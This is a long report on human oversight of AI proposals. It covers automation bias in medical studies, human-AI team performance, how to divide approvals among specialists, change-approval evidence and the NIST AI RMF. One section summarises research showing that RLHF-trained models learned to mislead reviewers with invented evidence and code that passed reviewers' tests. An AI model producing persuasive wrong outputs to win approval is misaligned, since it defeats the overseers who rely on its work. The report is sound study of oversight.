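| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

Without AI, the three groups rated these scans almost identically, so a test of unaided reading would not have shown which readers would be swayed by the AI's errors. The very experienced readers did not change their ratings at all, unlike their counterparts in the mammogram experiment. But the study had only nine readers across the three groups, and all of the AI's errors were false alarms, which give the reader a specific mark to check and dismiss.

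In 2026, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reported a similar contrast between advanced radiology trainees, who had completed a dedicated breast imaging rotation, and early-stage trainees, who had not. When a patient had cancer and the AI's estimate was misleading, the early-stage trainees' diagnostic accuracy fell by nearly half, while the advanced trainees' accuracy held steady.

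Even when the AI's estimates were correct, the early-stage trainees chose the right BI-RADS category for only 44% of cancers, although they chose the right next step for the patient in 92% of cases. Someone who cannot interpret the evidence may therefore fail to benefit from good advice as well as fail to resist bad advice. The advanced trainees had more general experience as well as the rotation, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. Together with the passport results, though, it suggests that an organisation should ask about an approver's specific training before their length of service.

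### Why experts still follow wrong advice

Experience improved the results in all of these medical experiments, but the very experienced mammogram readers still misjudged more than half of the wrongly labelled cases. This may be partly because AI suggestions change what people look at. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment in which an AI tool failed to flag cancers. The median share of cancers that radiologists detected fell from 71% to 39%, and eye-tracking showed that they looked at the cancers less often and for less time. Radiologists' skill does little to prevent these omission errors if they hardly look at the area containing the cancer.

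In Gaube and colleagues' experiment, radiologists rated advice as lower in quality if they thought it came from an AI system, but the supposed source made no significant difference to their diagnoses. An organisation would therefore have to check what its reviewers do when the AI is wrong, because asking whether they trust it reveals little about how well they catch its errors.

Some physicians with high overall accuracy corrected neither of the two errors they were shown, because a physician can score well across all eight cases by being right whenever the advice is right. Among radiologists, more years of experience went with more accurate diagnoses overall, but none of the characteristics that Gaube and colleagues measured significantly predicted which physicians would follow wrong advice. With only two errors per person, luck also played a large part in who corrected both.

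Wrong advice was especially harmful in cases that tested known weak points in reading chest X-rays. Radiologists and other physicians often overlook disease behind the heart and at the tops of the lungs, and when the AI's advice also missed it, they had little reason to look again. A reviewer may therefore be least likely to catch an AI's error where people tend to make the same error. An organisation that relies on a person to catch what the AI misses needs to know whether the two miss different things.

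General training in AI does not solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

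The physicians with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those with faulty ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The physicians with faulty recommendations also got their first-choice diagnosis right less often, 76.1% of the time compared with 90.5%. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary by NEJM Clinician.

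The average understates the harm from faulty recommendations, because half of the faulty group's recommendations were sound. If those physicians did as well as the others on the three sound cases, they must have scored about 28 points lower on the three faulty ones. A medical degree and 20 hours of AI training were not enough to prevent this harm. All the participants had both, so the trial cannot show whether training or greater medical skill reduced it.

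### Science questions and web searches

The GPQA question set (Rein et al., 2024) gives an idea of how far a capable approver without specialist knowledge can get by looking up what a proposal depends on. Specialists wrote its 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry so that a web search would not easily answer them.

*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises a test in which people who held or were studying for a doctorate in the relevant field answered 65% of the questions correctly, or 74% after discounting questions that the experts later identified as flawed. Highly skilled people from outside the field answered 34% correctly, despite unrestricted web access and an average of more than 30 minutes per question.

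Each question has four options, so random guessing would give a score of about 25%. If people guess whenever they do not know the answer, the outsiders' score of 34% means they knew the answer to about 12% of the questions, even after half an hour of searching. The same calculation gives about 53% for the experts.

GPQA tests whether people can answer questions, not whether they can spot an AI's mistakes. Checking can be easier than answering, for instance when the reviewer can repeat a calculation in the proposal. It can also be harder, because a fluent argument for the wrong answer may persuade someone who would otherwise have stayed unsure. GPQA's questions are also deliberately difficult, whereas many approvals depend on something a non-specialist can look up in five minutes. But when a proposal depends on specialist knowledge, an approver's access to a search engine is weak evidence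 that they can judge it.

A specialist who gets a third of GPQA questions wrong will disagree with many correct answers from an AI system that performs better. When Rein and colleagues released the benchmark, the language model GPT-4 scored 39% on its hardest subset, and later models have done substantially better. As models improve, fewer specialists can correct them on questions like these just by comparing the model's answer with their own.

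### When training makes errors more convincing

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developers train the first model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes wrong answers harder for people to catch.

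The study tested reviewers on two tasks. In the reading task, 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, saw a long passage, a question with two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them. They had three minutes to decide which was correct. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could write and run their own tests. The reviewers did not know whether an output came from a model before or after the training.

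Wen and colleagues compared cases in which both versions of a model were wrong. They trained the reading model in two ways, once with ratings of answers to the same kind of question and once with general preferences from a public chatbot comparison site. The programming task had too few human ratings, so they rewarded programs that passed two simple tests, which imitated how the reviewers checked code. The hit rates follow from the shares of wrong outputs that reviewers accepted:

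| Task | Hit rate before training | Hit rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific ratings | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Programming | 70.4% | 52.1% |

The training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people approved more of their outputs because the outputs looked better. With task-specific ratings, reviewers of the trained reading model made the wrong judgment 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

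The reviewers tried just as hard with the trained models, using the full three minutes for both versions of the reading model and spending slightly longer on the trained coding model's programs than on the original's. But the trained reading model made up more plausible evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The original sometimes began by defending one answer and finished by defending the other, which revealed its mistake.

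The programming results help explain why expertise in a field differs from skill at detecting AI errors in it. The reviewers knew Python and had sensible habits, such as looking for common mistakes like reading past the end of a list, and writing a few simple tests. After training, the model made fewer of those mistakes, but some of its wrong programs passed every test the reviewers wrote. Its code was also harder to read, so reviewers relied even more on their tests. They knew enough to recognise a faulty program, but their way of checking no longer found the faults this model produced.

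With more time, reviewers might have got many of the reading judgments right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), which is more than most people can read carefully in three minutes. Groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the answer key. The reviewers needed more reading time to do well, but not a doctorate. If an organisation gives a competent approver three minutes for a long document, that person's hit rate may be the same as an incompetent approver's.

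Wen and colleagues did not compare reviewers with different levels of skill, so their experiment doesn't show whether stronger programmers would have caught more errors. The models were also small, with about seven billion adjustable values each, and date from 2023 or 2024. Models trained on whether answers were actually correct misled people far less often, which suggests that training on human approval caused the problem.

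Organisations that assign oversight to domain experts, or to people trained to spot AI failures, still lack a direct comparison of the two groups. The experiments described here either compare people with more and less skill in one field or test a single group. None tests both groups on the same AI errors.

### When adding a person helps

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, AI alone and the two together performed. In more than 95% of the human-AI combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

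The researchers expressed each difference as Hedges' *g*, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of individual scores. Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). For tasks in which people chose between fixed options, which is what approval usually involves, the difference from the better of the two was −0.27.

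People and AI together performed better than either alone when people were the stronger of the two (*g* = 0.46 relative to people alone), but adding a person to a stronger AI reduced performance (*g* = −0.54 relative to the AI alone).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same design, the same pool of participants and an AI with the same accuracy on different tasks:

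| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

On the bird task, people made up for many of the AI's errors and accepted enough of its good answers to do better than they did alone. On the hotel reviews, they overruled the AI too often when it was right, or failed to overrule it when it was wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. This is consistent with the medical results, in which specialists were more likely to reject wrong advice and to follow right advice.

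The type of participant, however, made no significant difference. This can still be consistent with the experiments on radiologists and facial examiners, because Vaccaro and colleagues combined experiments with different tasks and AI systems. A doctor may be less accurate than a very good diagnostic system, while a member of the public may be more accurate than a mediocre bird classifier. For approval, it matters how the person compares with the particular AI on the particular question, which can't be inferred from a job title.

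Most of these experiments counted all errors equally, so the results do not justify removing people whenever an AI has the higher average score. Vaccaro and colleagues note that in areas such as radiology or bail, a person who reduces the number of rare but very harmful errors may be worth including even if average accuracy falls. That benefit depends on whether the person can recognise those errors, so an organisation would have to test reviewers on them rather than on a typical sample of cases.

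The experiments also ended before today's models existed. On tasks where newer systems now outperform people, the finding about AI that performs better alone applies, and reviewers who improved results in 2022 may no longer do so. An organisation would therefore need to repeat the comparison when it replaces the model.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a 2026 reanalysis of the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues had used, found that most of the research left out features that help people learn, such as telling them whether their decisions were right. People and AI together performed somewhat better in the experiments that did provide this feedback. The reanalysis describes the link as tentative because it compares different experiments, none of which was designed to isolate the effect of learning. If the link holds, the average result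 underestimates what reviewers can achieve when they get feedback. The same would be much less true of reviewers like the passport staff, who can check 60 lists a day for years without learning which of their answers were wrong.

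## Which questions belong to domain experts, operators, security staff and lawyers

Reviewers need expertise in the specific question a proposal raises, and many proposals raise several. ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?* gives the example of an AI agent that handles invoices, which may settle a small discrepancy, pass an unusual invoice to the finance team or change a supplier's bank details. A single setting labelled "human approved" would hide the differences between these decisions.

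The request in the hospital example raises at least four questions. Domain experts judge whether the new dose threshold is safe. Operators judge whether the hospital can run the change overnight and undo it. Security staff determine what the agent and the vendor can access, and lawyers determine whether the hospital may send the patient records.

### What each role can judge

Domain experts can judge whether a proposal is right in their own subject, such as whether a dose is safe or a claim looks fraudulent. They need the underlying material as well as the AI's summary. A pharmacist reviewing the dose threshold would want a list of the drugs it affects, a sample of the warnings doctors dismissed, and the outcomes for those patients. Pharmacists usually can't tell how a software change will behave once it is live. If a pharmacist approves the change in the operator's place, a good threshold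 may go live when the only person who can restore the old one is unavailable.

Operators run the AI system, or the process it acts on, from day to day. They can judge whether a change will work in practice, what else depends on it and how to reverse it. To do so, they need results from a test on a copy of the live system, a tested way to reverse the change, and the staff rota. When the FCA, the UK's financial regulator, reviewed how financial firms change their technology, participants in its workshops stressed the value of well-tested plans for reversing changes. But operators typically can't judge whether a system that runs smoothly is doing the right thing. If an operator approves a change in the pharmacist's place, it may go live without a fault and cut warnings by 38% as predicted, but let dangerous doses through without a warning.

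Security staff can judge who can get into a system, what each account can do there, and how much damage a mistake or an attacker could cause. They need a list of the agent's permissions, the route the data will take and the access logs, none of which may be in the proposed change itself. The Financial Times attributed a December 2025 outage at Amazon's cloud business to an AI coding tool, but Amazon blamed "misconfigured access controls" in a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down*. If Amazon is right, someone who read only the code could easily have missed the problem. Security staff are less able to judge whether an authorised action is wise or lawful. If they approve a data transfer in the lawyer's place, a hospital may encrypt 4,000 records correctly but send them to a company that has no right to receive them.

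Lawyers and data protection officers can judge whether the organisation may do what the AI proposes, and on what conditions. To do so, they need other people to tell them what the records contain, what the vendor will do with them and where it will keep them, as well as what the contract requires. A lawyer may advise a hospital that it can lawfully send records to a vendor provided nobody can identify the patients. Someone with the right technical skills must then establish whether anybody can, before the hospital relies on that advice. If the lawyer also approves the security, the hospital may end up relying on a contract that forbids leaks but doesn't prevent them.

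Some evidence suggests that a mix of knowledge helps. The FCA found that firms with fewer incidents from failed changes drew on a wide range of technical and business knowledge to understand a change's possible effects. This is a correlation, and those firms may also have been better run in other ways.

### The manager who accepts the remaining risk

Some risk usually remains after the specialists have answered, and an accountable manager has to decide whether to take it. The manager needs to know that a competent person answered each question, what those people were unsure about, what the organisation stands to gain, and who will stop the system if it goes wrong. The manager does not need to verify the pharmacist's calculations or the vendor's encryption.

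Donna Wilczek of the software company Basware told ITPro that "accountability follows ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake". In her view, an executive who approves an agent's role is responsible for that design, while an employee who reviews one exception is responsible only for the decision they can actually make. Daria Hvizdalova of Make, another software company, wants every important AI workflow to have a named owner with the authority to change or suspend it. These are opinions, and the article gives no data on whether such owners reduce harm.

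Without checking the technical facts, a manager can still compare the specialists' answers and notice when they don't fit together.

### The hospital request, question by question

| Question | Who answers | Evidence they need | A good reason to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it safe to warn only above 125% of the recommended maximum? | Pharmacist or physician | Drugs and patients affected; dismissed warnings and their outcomes | For some drugs, 125% is already harmful |
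| Can the ward run the change and reverse it? | Operator | Test on a copy of the system; a way back that someone has tried; tonight's rota | Nobody on shift can restore the old threshold |
| What can the agent and the vendor get into? | Security staff | The agent's credentials and permissions; the transfer route; who can enter the test environment | The vendor's test environment is open to outsiders |
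| May the hospital send these records? | Lawyer or data protection officer | Contents of the records; purpose; contract; storage location | The contract does not cover this use |
| Is the remaining risk worth taking? | Accountable manager | The four answers and any open doubts | The benefit is too small to justify the risk |

In this invented example, the pharmacist replies that 125% is acceptable for most drugs but dangerous for those whose effective dose is close to a harmful one. The request applies one number to every drug, so neither "Approve all" nor "Reject all" is the right answer. The agent should submit a new request with exceptions for those drugs.

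The request also has a fault that each of the four specialists could miss while approving their own part, because none of their questions covers it. The vendor needs the records to test the threshold, but the threshold goes live at 02:00, perhaps before the vendor has tested it. A manager who reads the whole request can notice this without knowing any pharmacology.

At 21:40, the duty manager can properly judge whether the hospital can wait until morning, refuse to let a change go live when nobody on shift can reverse it, and keep the records in the hospital until a lawyer has answered. If someone else has approved a change and it goes wrong, she can order a return to the old threshold, because staff already know how that one works. She should not approve the new threshold or the transfer, although hospital policy allows her to.

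Leaving things as they are can be risky. If the prescribing software had stopped showing any warnings, waiting until morning could be the most dangerous option, and the duty manager would need an operator and a pharmacist who could respond within minutes. Dividing an approval among specialists only works if the hospital pays to have them available when requests arrive.

### Experts in the subject and experts in AI failure

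Someone trained to detect AI failures should interpret the agent's 94% confidence, since none of the four specialists is trained to do so. Faas and colleagues describe such a person as the alternative to a domain expert. This reviewer might ask whether the agent's earlier proposals at 94% confidence were right 94% of the time, and whether an update has changed the system since.

Model validators would still need the pharmacist. ITPro warns that a specialist who understands model validation but not the work itself could miss the most consequential change. For example, a validator might confirm that the agent is right 94% of the time without realising that the 6% it gets wrong includes the most dangerous drugs.

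Domain experts may in turn need to know something about how the AI fails. Faas and colleagues gave people with backgrounds in psychology or computer science 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 student test answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Participants were more positive about concentrating on borderline cases and about learning the AI's strengths and weaknesses so that they could look for undeserved marks. These findings describe participants' experience and do not establish which approach catches the most errors, but they suggest that an AI specialist could find out where errors are likely and a domain expert could then examine those cases.

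### Recording who oversees what

*Keeping an Eye on AI*, by Gaube and colleagues, provides a template for recording these arrangements. The template covers who the overseers are and whether they work alone or in a team (composition), what they know and can do (competence), what they are allowed to do (authority) and what they must do (responsibility). It also covers their intentions, their tools, and how they monitor the system and intervene.

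An organisation can fill in the template separately for three layers of oversight. Real-time overseers deal with individual outputs, systemic overseers follow the system's performance over time, and compliance overseers enforce laws and contracts.

One of the worked cases is air traffic control. AI tools predict traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead, forecast the paths of aircraft, warn of collisions and recommend ways to avoid them. The real-time layer consists of front-line controllers and their supervisors:

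| | Controllers | Supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Traffic patterns, aircraft performance, local airspace and weather | System behaviour, coordination and allocation of resources |
| Authority | Override or ignore the AI, disable faulty systems, reallocate work, call in technical teams | The same |
| Responsibility | Preventing incidents in their own sector and at its boundaries | Spotting conflicts across sectors and keeping traffic evenly spread |

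Because both groups have the same authority, whoever sees a fault first can act on it, but it can also be unclear who should act. For example, these tools are known to create a new conflict when they solve another. If the new conflict is at the boundary between two sectors, the controller and the supervisor are both responsible for it, and each may expect the other to deal with it. Gaube and colleagues list unclear responsibilities between controllers and supervisors among the ways this oversight could fail.

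Controllers also can't repair a tool that gave them a bad prediction, so the systemic layer logs intermediate steps, such as the wind estimates the AI used. Experts can then trace why a prediction was wrong, and developers can update the system.

A completed template records what an organisation believes about its overseers, such as "deep expertise in traffic patterns", not their measured hit rates. Gaube and colleagues report that the template clarified responsibilities in the four cases they tried, but they filled it in themselves and did not test whether it improves oversight.

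### When several people are responsible

Diffusion of responsibility occurs when each person does less because others are responsible too. Gaube and colleagues found this risk when they applied the template to an AI system that scores recorded job interviews. In that case, two designated overseers shared responsibility.

In the completed template, a technician watches for shifts in the scores of different applicant groups, and compliance officers assess whether reported problems are really about fairness. Either can stop the system, and the instructions tell all overseers to use their own discretion. A technician who sees a worrying shift could leave the decision to the compliance officers, who might assume the technician would have stopped the system if the problem were serious.

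Two reviewers can be worse than one if each relies on the other. A single reviewer who catches 80% of wrong proposals misses 20%. Two such reviewers who check the same question independently miss only 4% between them. But if that reliance lowers each reviewer's catch rate to 50%, together they miss 25%. The pair does better than the single reviewer only if each catches more than about 55% (1 − √0.2).

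Giving each question to one named person makes it harder for reviewers to assume that a colleague will deal with it. This does not help with questions nobody has listed, such as whether the vendor will finish testing before 02:00, so someone still has to read the whole request.

### Three ways to combine sign-offs

An organisation can let every reviewer veto a proposal on any grounds, let each reviewer veto it only on the question assigned to them, or have one person decide after consulting the others.

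Vetoes have a cost even when every reviewer is careful. If four independent reviewers each wrongly block 5% of sound proposals, the share that passes all four is 0.95⁴, or 81.5%, so together they block 18.5%. (The total would be lower if they tended to object to the same proposals, and only 5% if they always did.)

We can compare the arrangements using the earlier invented example, in which 5% of 1,000 proposals are wrong, L = 10 and C = 1. Suppose each wrong proposal has a single fault, which the specialist in that field catches 80% of the time. When a proposal is sound in a specialist's own field, the specialist still objects by mistake 5% of the time. If the rules let specialists object on other grounds, they also object at random to 5% of all proposals over matters they can't judge.

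| Arrangement | Sound proposals blocked | Wrong proposals approved | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 0 | 50 | 500 |
| Veto on any ground | 320 | 7.0 | 390 |
| Veto on own question only | 176 | 8.6 | 262 |
| One person decides and overrules half of all objections at random | 91 | 27.8 | 370 |
| One person decides and overrules half of the mistaken objections and a fifth of the correct ones | 91 | 16.7 | 258 |

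(In the last two rows, specialists object only on their own question.)

Restricting each veto to the specialist's own question lets through 144 more sound proposals and fewer than two more wrong ones. Having one person decide works about as well if that person can tell a good objection from a bad one, and much less well if they can't. The decision-maker needs some ability to judge the specialists' reasons, but doesn't have to be able to find the faults themselves.

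Dividing the work among four reviewers also raises more false alarms. A single reviewer who could judge all four questions, with the earlier hit rate of 80% and false-alarm rate of 5%, would therefore reduce the loss to 147.5. Few people can judge all of pharmacology, software operations, security and law, but a proposal that raises only one or two of the questions does not need all four specialists. Two reviewers would wrongly block 9.75% of sound proposals instead of 18.5%.

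An organisation can use different rules for different questions. A lawyer should be able to veto an illegal transfer, so that a manager cannot approve it to save money. Security risk is more often a matter of degree, and a manager who understands the security officer's reasons can weigh it against the benefits. If the manager thinks a specialist is mistaken, a second specialist in the same field is better placed to judge who is right.

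### Outside boards and peer review in software

Software companies have long faced a similar choice. Many require changes to be approved by a senior manager or a change advisory board, which is a committee from outside the team. Others rely on peer review, in which another developer checks the work during development.

The *2019 Accelerate State of DevOps Report* (Forsgren, Humble and Frazelle, 2019), from Google's DORA research programme, drew on six years of data from over 31,000 professionals. It concludes that approval by outside boards or senior managers slows delivery, and it found no evidence that more formal outside review is associated with fewer failed changes.

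DORA suggests that people far removed from a change may not understand its implications. Slow approval also leads teams to release changes less often and in larger batches, which carry more risk. DORA recommends peer review supported by automated tests. Peer review also meets the common requirement that someone other than the author approve a change, although a close colleague may not be fully independent.

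The FCA's review covered more than a million changes that financial firms made in 2019. Advisory boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and at some firms the board rejected none all year. About 3.8% of major changes caused an incident, compared with 1.6% of all changes. The FCA suggests that many boards may provide "flight control" more than assurance.

A high approval rate alone does not prove that a board is ineffective. If 4% of changes are faulty, a perfect reviewer would approve 96%. A board that never rejects anything is harder to defend, because it approves any faulty changes it sees. It may still have some effect if teams prepare more carefully because they expect questions.

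Outside approval may still help, since these findings are only correlations. DORA notes that organisations often add approvals in response to stability problems, so boards may be more common where changes already fail more often, which could hide a benefit. The FCA also found that firms with governance arrangements more than a year old had proportionally fewer incidents from changes, and it describes manual testing and peer review as prone to human error. Both sets of data were collected before AI agents wrote much code.

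DORA's research on change approval mostly concerns whether a change will break a system, which another developer on the team is well placed to judge. That developer is unlikely to know whether patient records are allowed to leave the hospital. DORA recommends building security controls into the development tools rather than checking each change by hand. It still recommends a role for advisory boards in major business decisions, such as whether an earlier launch is worth the added risk, which is a question for the accountable manager.

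### Seniority as a proxy for skill

In March 2026, after outages on Amazon's shopping site, the Financial Times reported that the company would require junior and mid-level engineers to get sign-off from more senior engineers for AI-assisted changes. *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026) includes both that report and Amazon's denial that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools.

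Other reports describe a broader measure. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an internal document promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day programme covering about 335 critical systems that requires two people to review an engineer's work before any code change. This could be consistent with Amazon's denial, because the requirement as described applies whether or not the engineer used AI.

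Whatever Amazon did, requiring senior approval is a natural response to AI errors. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* recommends it for AI-assisted changes that affect revenue, compliance or customer experience. The recommendation assumes that senior staff are better at catching these errors.

Amazon says only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. A reviewer who knew the wiki was outdated might have caught the mistake. A mid-level engineer who works on the system every day could have known this, while a senior engineer from another team might have believed the advice too. Amazon also says its systems let the error have a broader impact than it should have, which is a problem for operators to fix.

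Seniority is still some evidence of skill. Senior engineers have usually seen more failures, and they may find it easier to reject a colleague's change. Experience also helped radiologists resist wrong advice, although length of service made no difference to passport staff's accuracy.

A rule based on rank can also overload the people it relies on. If five juniors each submit eight changes a day and one senior engineer spends 15 minutes reviewing each change, the reviews take ten hours a day. The senior engineer must delay changes or check them less carefully. The reported rule would also add no check on senior engineers' AI-assisted changes, even though an AI tool could give them the same bad advice from the same outdated wiki.

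The two-person review that NDTV describes depends on how critical the system is, so it would also cover senior engineers' changes. It doesn't specify who the two reviewers should be. A company could choose them by planting known faults in sample changes to critical systems and seeing which engineers find the faults.

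## What the NIST AI Risk Management Framework says about roles

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* in January 2023. The framework describes who should take part in managing AI risks, which of them should work separately, and who answers for the outcome, but it does not name an approver for any type of decision. An organisation that has a pharmacist, an operator, a security officer and a lawyer approve different parts of a proposal is therefore applying the framework in its own way.

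### Four functions and a Playbook

NIST wrote the framework for organisations of any size in any sector, and divided AI risk management into four functions. Under GOVERN, an organisation sets its policies, responsibilities and attitude to risk. Under MAP, it works out what an AI system is for, where people will use it and whom it could harm. Under MEASURE, it tests the system and keeps monitoring it. Under MANAGE, it decides what to do about the risks, including whether to go ahead with the system.

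The functions contain 72 subcategories, which are short statements of what an organisation should have in place. GOVERN 2.1, for example, covers documented roles. An online companion, the Playbook, explains the subcategories and suggests actions for each. Organisations can choose which subcategories and suggested actions to use.

Some of the most useful advice about approvers is only in the Playbook, including that deployment decisions should be independent of vested interests, that domain experts often don't need to understand machine learning, and that organisations should test their oversight procedures before deployment. An organisation could satisfy the wording of all 72 subcategories without following any of this advice.

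### Naming who is responsible

Under GOVERN 2.1, everyone should know who does what in mapping, measuring and managing AI risks, and how these people communicate. GOVERN 2.2 covers training, and GOVERN 2.3 makes executive leaders responsible for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI systems.

The chapter on the *Govern* function in NIST's Playbook lists the positions that need defined responsibilities, from the board of directors to designers, testers, procurement staff and auditors. NIST suggests different training for technical staff, such as developers and operators, and for people in oversight roles, such as lawyers and auditors. It also recommends set routes for raising concerns. For the duty manager in the hospital example, that could be as simple as a phone number for the pharmacist on call.

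NIST suggests that executives declare how much risk the organisation will accept and delegate power and resources to the appropriate levels of management. They do not have to make every decision themselves, but they would still be responsible for how they delegate. If the hospital's executives let a duty manager approve changes to prescribing software, an investigator could cite GOVERN 2.3 to question that policy as well as her click on "Approve all". This gives her some protection against being blamed for a decision she was never equipped to make.

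NIST's *Map*, the Playbook chapter on the mapping function, calls oversight "a shared responsibility", and the framework makes everyone involved jointly responsible for judging whether AI is the right tool. On its own, this could lead each person to leave problems to someone else. But NIST also wants "a specific team and individual" to be responsible for managing AI risk. An organisation can do both by giving everyone a duty to report problems and one named person the duty to decide.

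### Separating builders from validators

In a caption, the framework recommends "as a best practice" that the people who build and use models be separate from those who verify and validate them. NIST follows an international standard in defining validation as confirming, with objective evidence, that a system meets the requirements of a specific intended use. Verification usually means checking a system against its specification.

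In the hospital example, a developer could verify that warnings appear only above 125% of the recommended maximum dose, as the request specified. To validate the threshold, someone would have to show that doctors can prescribe safely with it. That person would need to know pharmacology and be independent of the developer.

Appendix A, which describes the tasks of each group, adds that the people who verify and validate a system are ideally also different from those who test and evaluate it. The word "ideally" leaves room for organizations like a small clinic, which probably could not staff builders, testers and validators separately the way a large bank might.

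According to the Playbook, some organisations keep testers independent by having them report through a risk management department or directly to executives. NIST expects this independence to help counter groupthink and the sunk cost fallacy (continuing with a project because of the time or money already spent on it), and to make the testers' work harder to bypass or ignore.

MEASURE 1.3 applies the same idea to regular assessments of a system, which should involve internal experts who were not its front-line developers, independent assessors, or both. The organisation should also consult domain experts, users, people outside the development or deployment team, and affected communities "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance". A software engineer from another team could therefore meet MEASURE 1.3's requirement for independence, and an organisation with a high tolerance for risk could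 decide that it need not consult a pharmacist.

MEASURE 4.2 gives domain experts a more definite role, because their input helps establish whether a system is performing as intended. However, it does not give them the authority to block a deployment.

The *Measure* chapter of NIST's Playbook also suggests that organisations assess whether their testers and overseers have enough independence, standing and resources to do their work. An organisation chart would not be sufficient evidence, because a tester may report to a different manager and still find that nobody delays a launch because of a failed test.

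An organisation that buys an AI system has less control over these separations because it cannot choose who validates the model at the supplier. The Center for Inclusive Change, commenting on the framework's second draft, pointed out that procurement, deployment, monitoring and incident handling differ for buyers and involve different people. Appendix A of the final version assigns procurement tasks to people with financial, legal or policy authority over purchases.

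NIST warns that a supplier may not be open about how it measured risk, and may tolerate more or less risk than the buyer does. A hospital would therefore need to validate the system for its own patients, even if the vendor had carefully separated its teams.

### Overseers and users

GOVERN 3.2 calls for policies that "define and differentiate" people's roles in working with AI systems and in overseeing them. NIST's Playbook recommends distinguishing the people who oversee a system from those who use or interact with it, and setting proficiency standards for both groups.

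The distinction is useful because the two groups have different goals. A doctor who dismisses a dose warning is trying to finish a prescription, not to check whether the warnings work well overall. The hospital's AI agent did not account for this when it treated the doctors' dismissals as a reason to show fewer warnings. An overseer would have checked how many of those dismissals were mistakes.

The distinction between using an AI system and overseeing it is less clear for case-level approval. A radiologist who overrides an AI tool's reading of a scan is using the tool to make a diagnosis, but Gaube and colleagues would also call her a real-time overseer. In Appendix A, she fits best with the users who interpret an AI system's output. The appendix assigns "Governance and Oversight" tasks to people with management, fiduciary and legal authority, mainly senior leaders and the board.

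NIST uses "oversight" both for monitoring an AI system and for governing the organisation that runs it. A duty manager could have oversight in the governing sense without being able to judge any of the system's proposals. An organisation that follows GOVERN 3.2 should specify which kind each role involves.

Appendix C describes three ways to divide decisions between people and AI. The AI system may decide alone, leave the decision to a human expert, or offer an additional opinion to a human decision-maker. NIST accepts that some systems, such as those that improve video compression, may need no human oversight, while others may require it. The appendix does not specify which arrangement each decision should use.

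### Who decides whether to deploy a system

Several parts of the framework concern the go/no-go decision. After mapping a system's context, an organisation should know enough to make an initial decision about whether to design, develop or deploy it. Under MEASURE 2.6, tests should show that the system is safe and that the remaining risk is within the organisation's tolerance. MANAGE 1.1 then covers the decision itself, but its wording, "A determination is made", does not specify who makes it.

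NIST's Playbook chapter *Manage* does not name the decision-maker either. It recommends using the test results to weigh the system's risks against its benefits. Read with GOVERN 2.3, this means that executives are responsible for the decision to deploy, whether they make it themselves, appoint a committee or delegate it to one manager.

In the Playbook, NIST accepts that stakeholders' feedback can inform go/no-go decisions, but says the decisions should be independent of stakeholders' "vested financial or reputational interests". This is hard to reconcile with GOVERN 2.3, because the executives responsible for a deployment often have those interests. They may have approved its budget and announced it to investors.

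NIST doesn't explain how to resolve this conflict, but it would help to follow another suggestion in the same chapter, which is to set a maximum level of risk above which the organisation will not deploy a system. If the organisation sets this limit before anyone has seen the test results, an executive who wants to deploy a system that exceeds it has to change the limit first, and colleagues can see the change and ask why. A limit set after the tests offers much less protection, since the executive can choose one that the system already meets.

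NIST also suggests considering a "no-go" decision when the risks are too difficult to map. The same reasoning supports the duty manager in refusing the agent's request, because she cannot estimate the danger to patients from what she sees on her screen.

NIST is more specific about stopping a system than about starting one. Under MANAGE 2.4, organisations should assign people responsibility for disengaging or deactivating a system that performs inconsistently with its intended use, and ensure they understand that responsibility. NIST says this may be necessary when, for example, risks exceed the organisation's tolerance or monitoring detects a danger that nobody can fix in time. It recommends setting thresholds for these decisions and planning backup systems.

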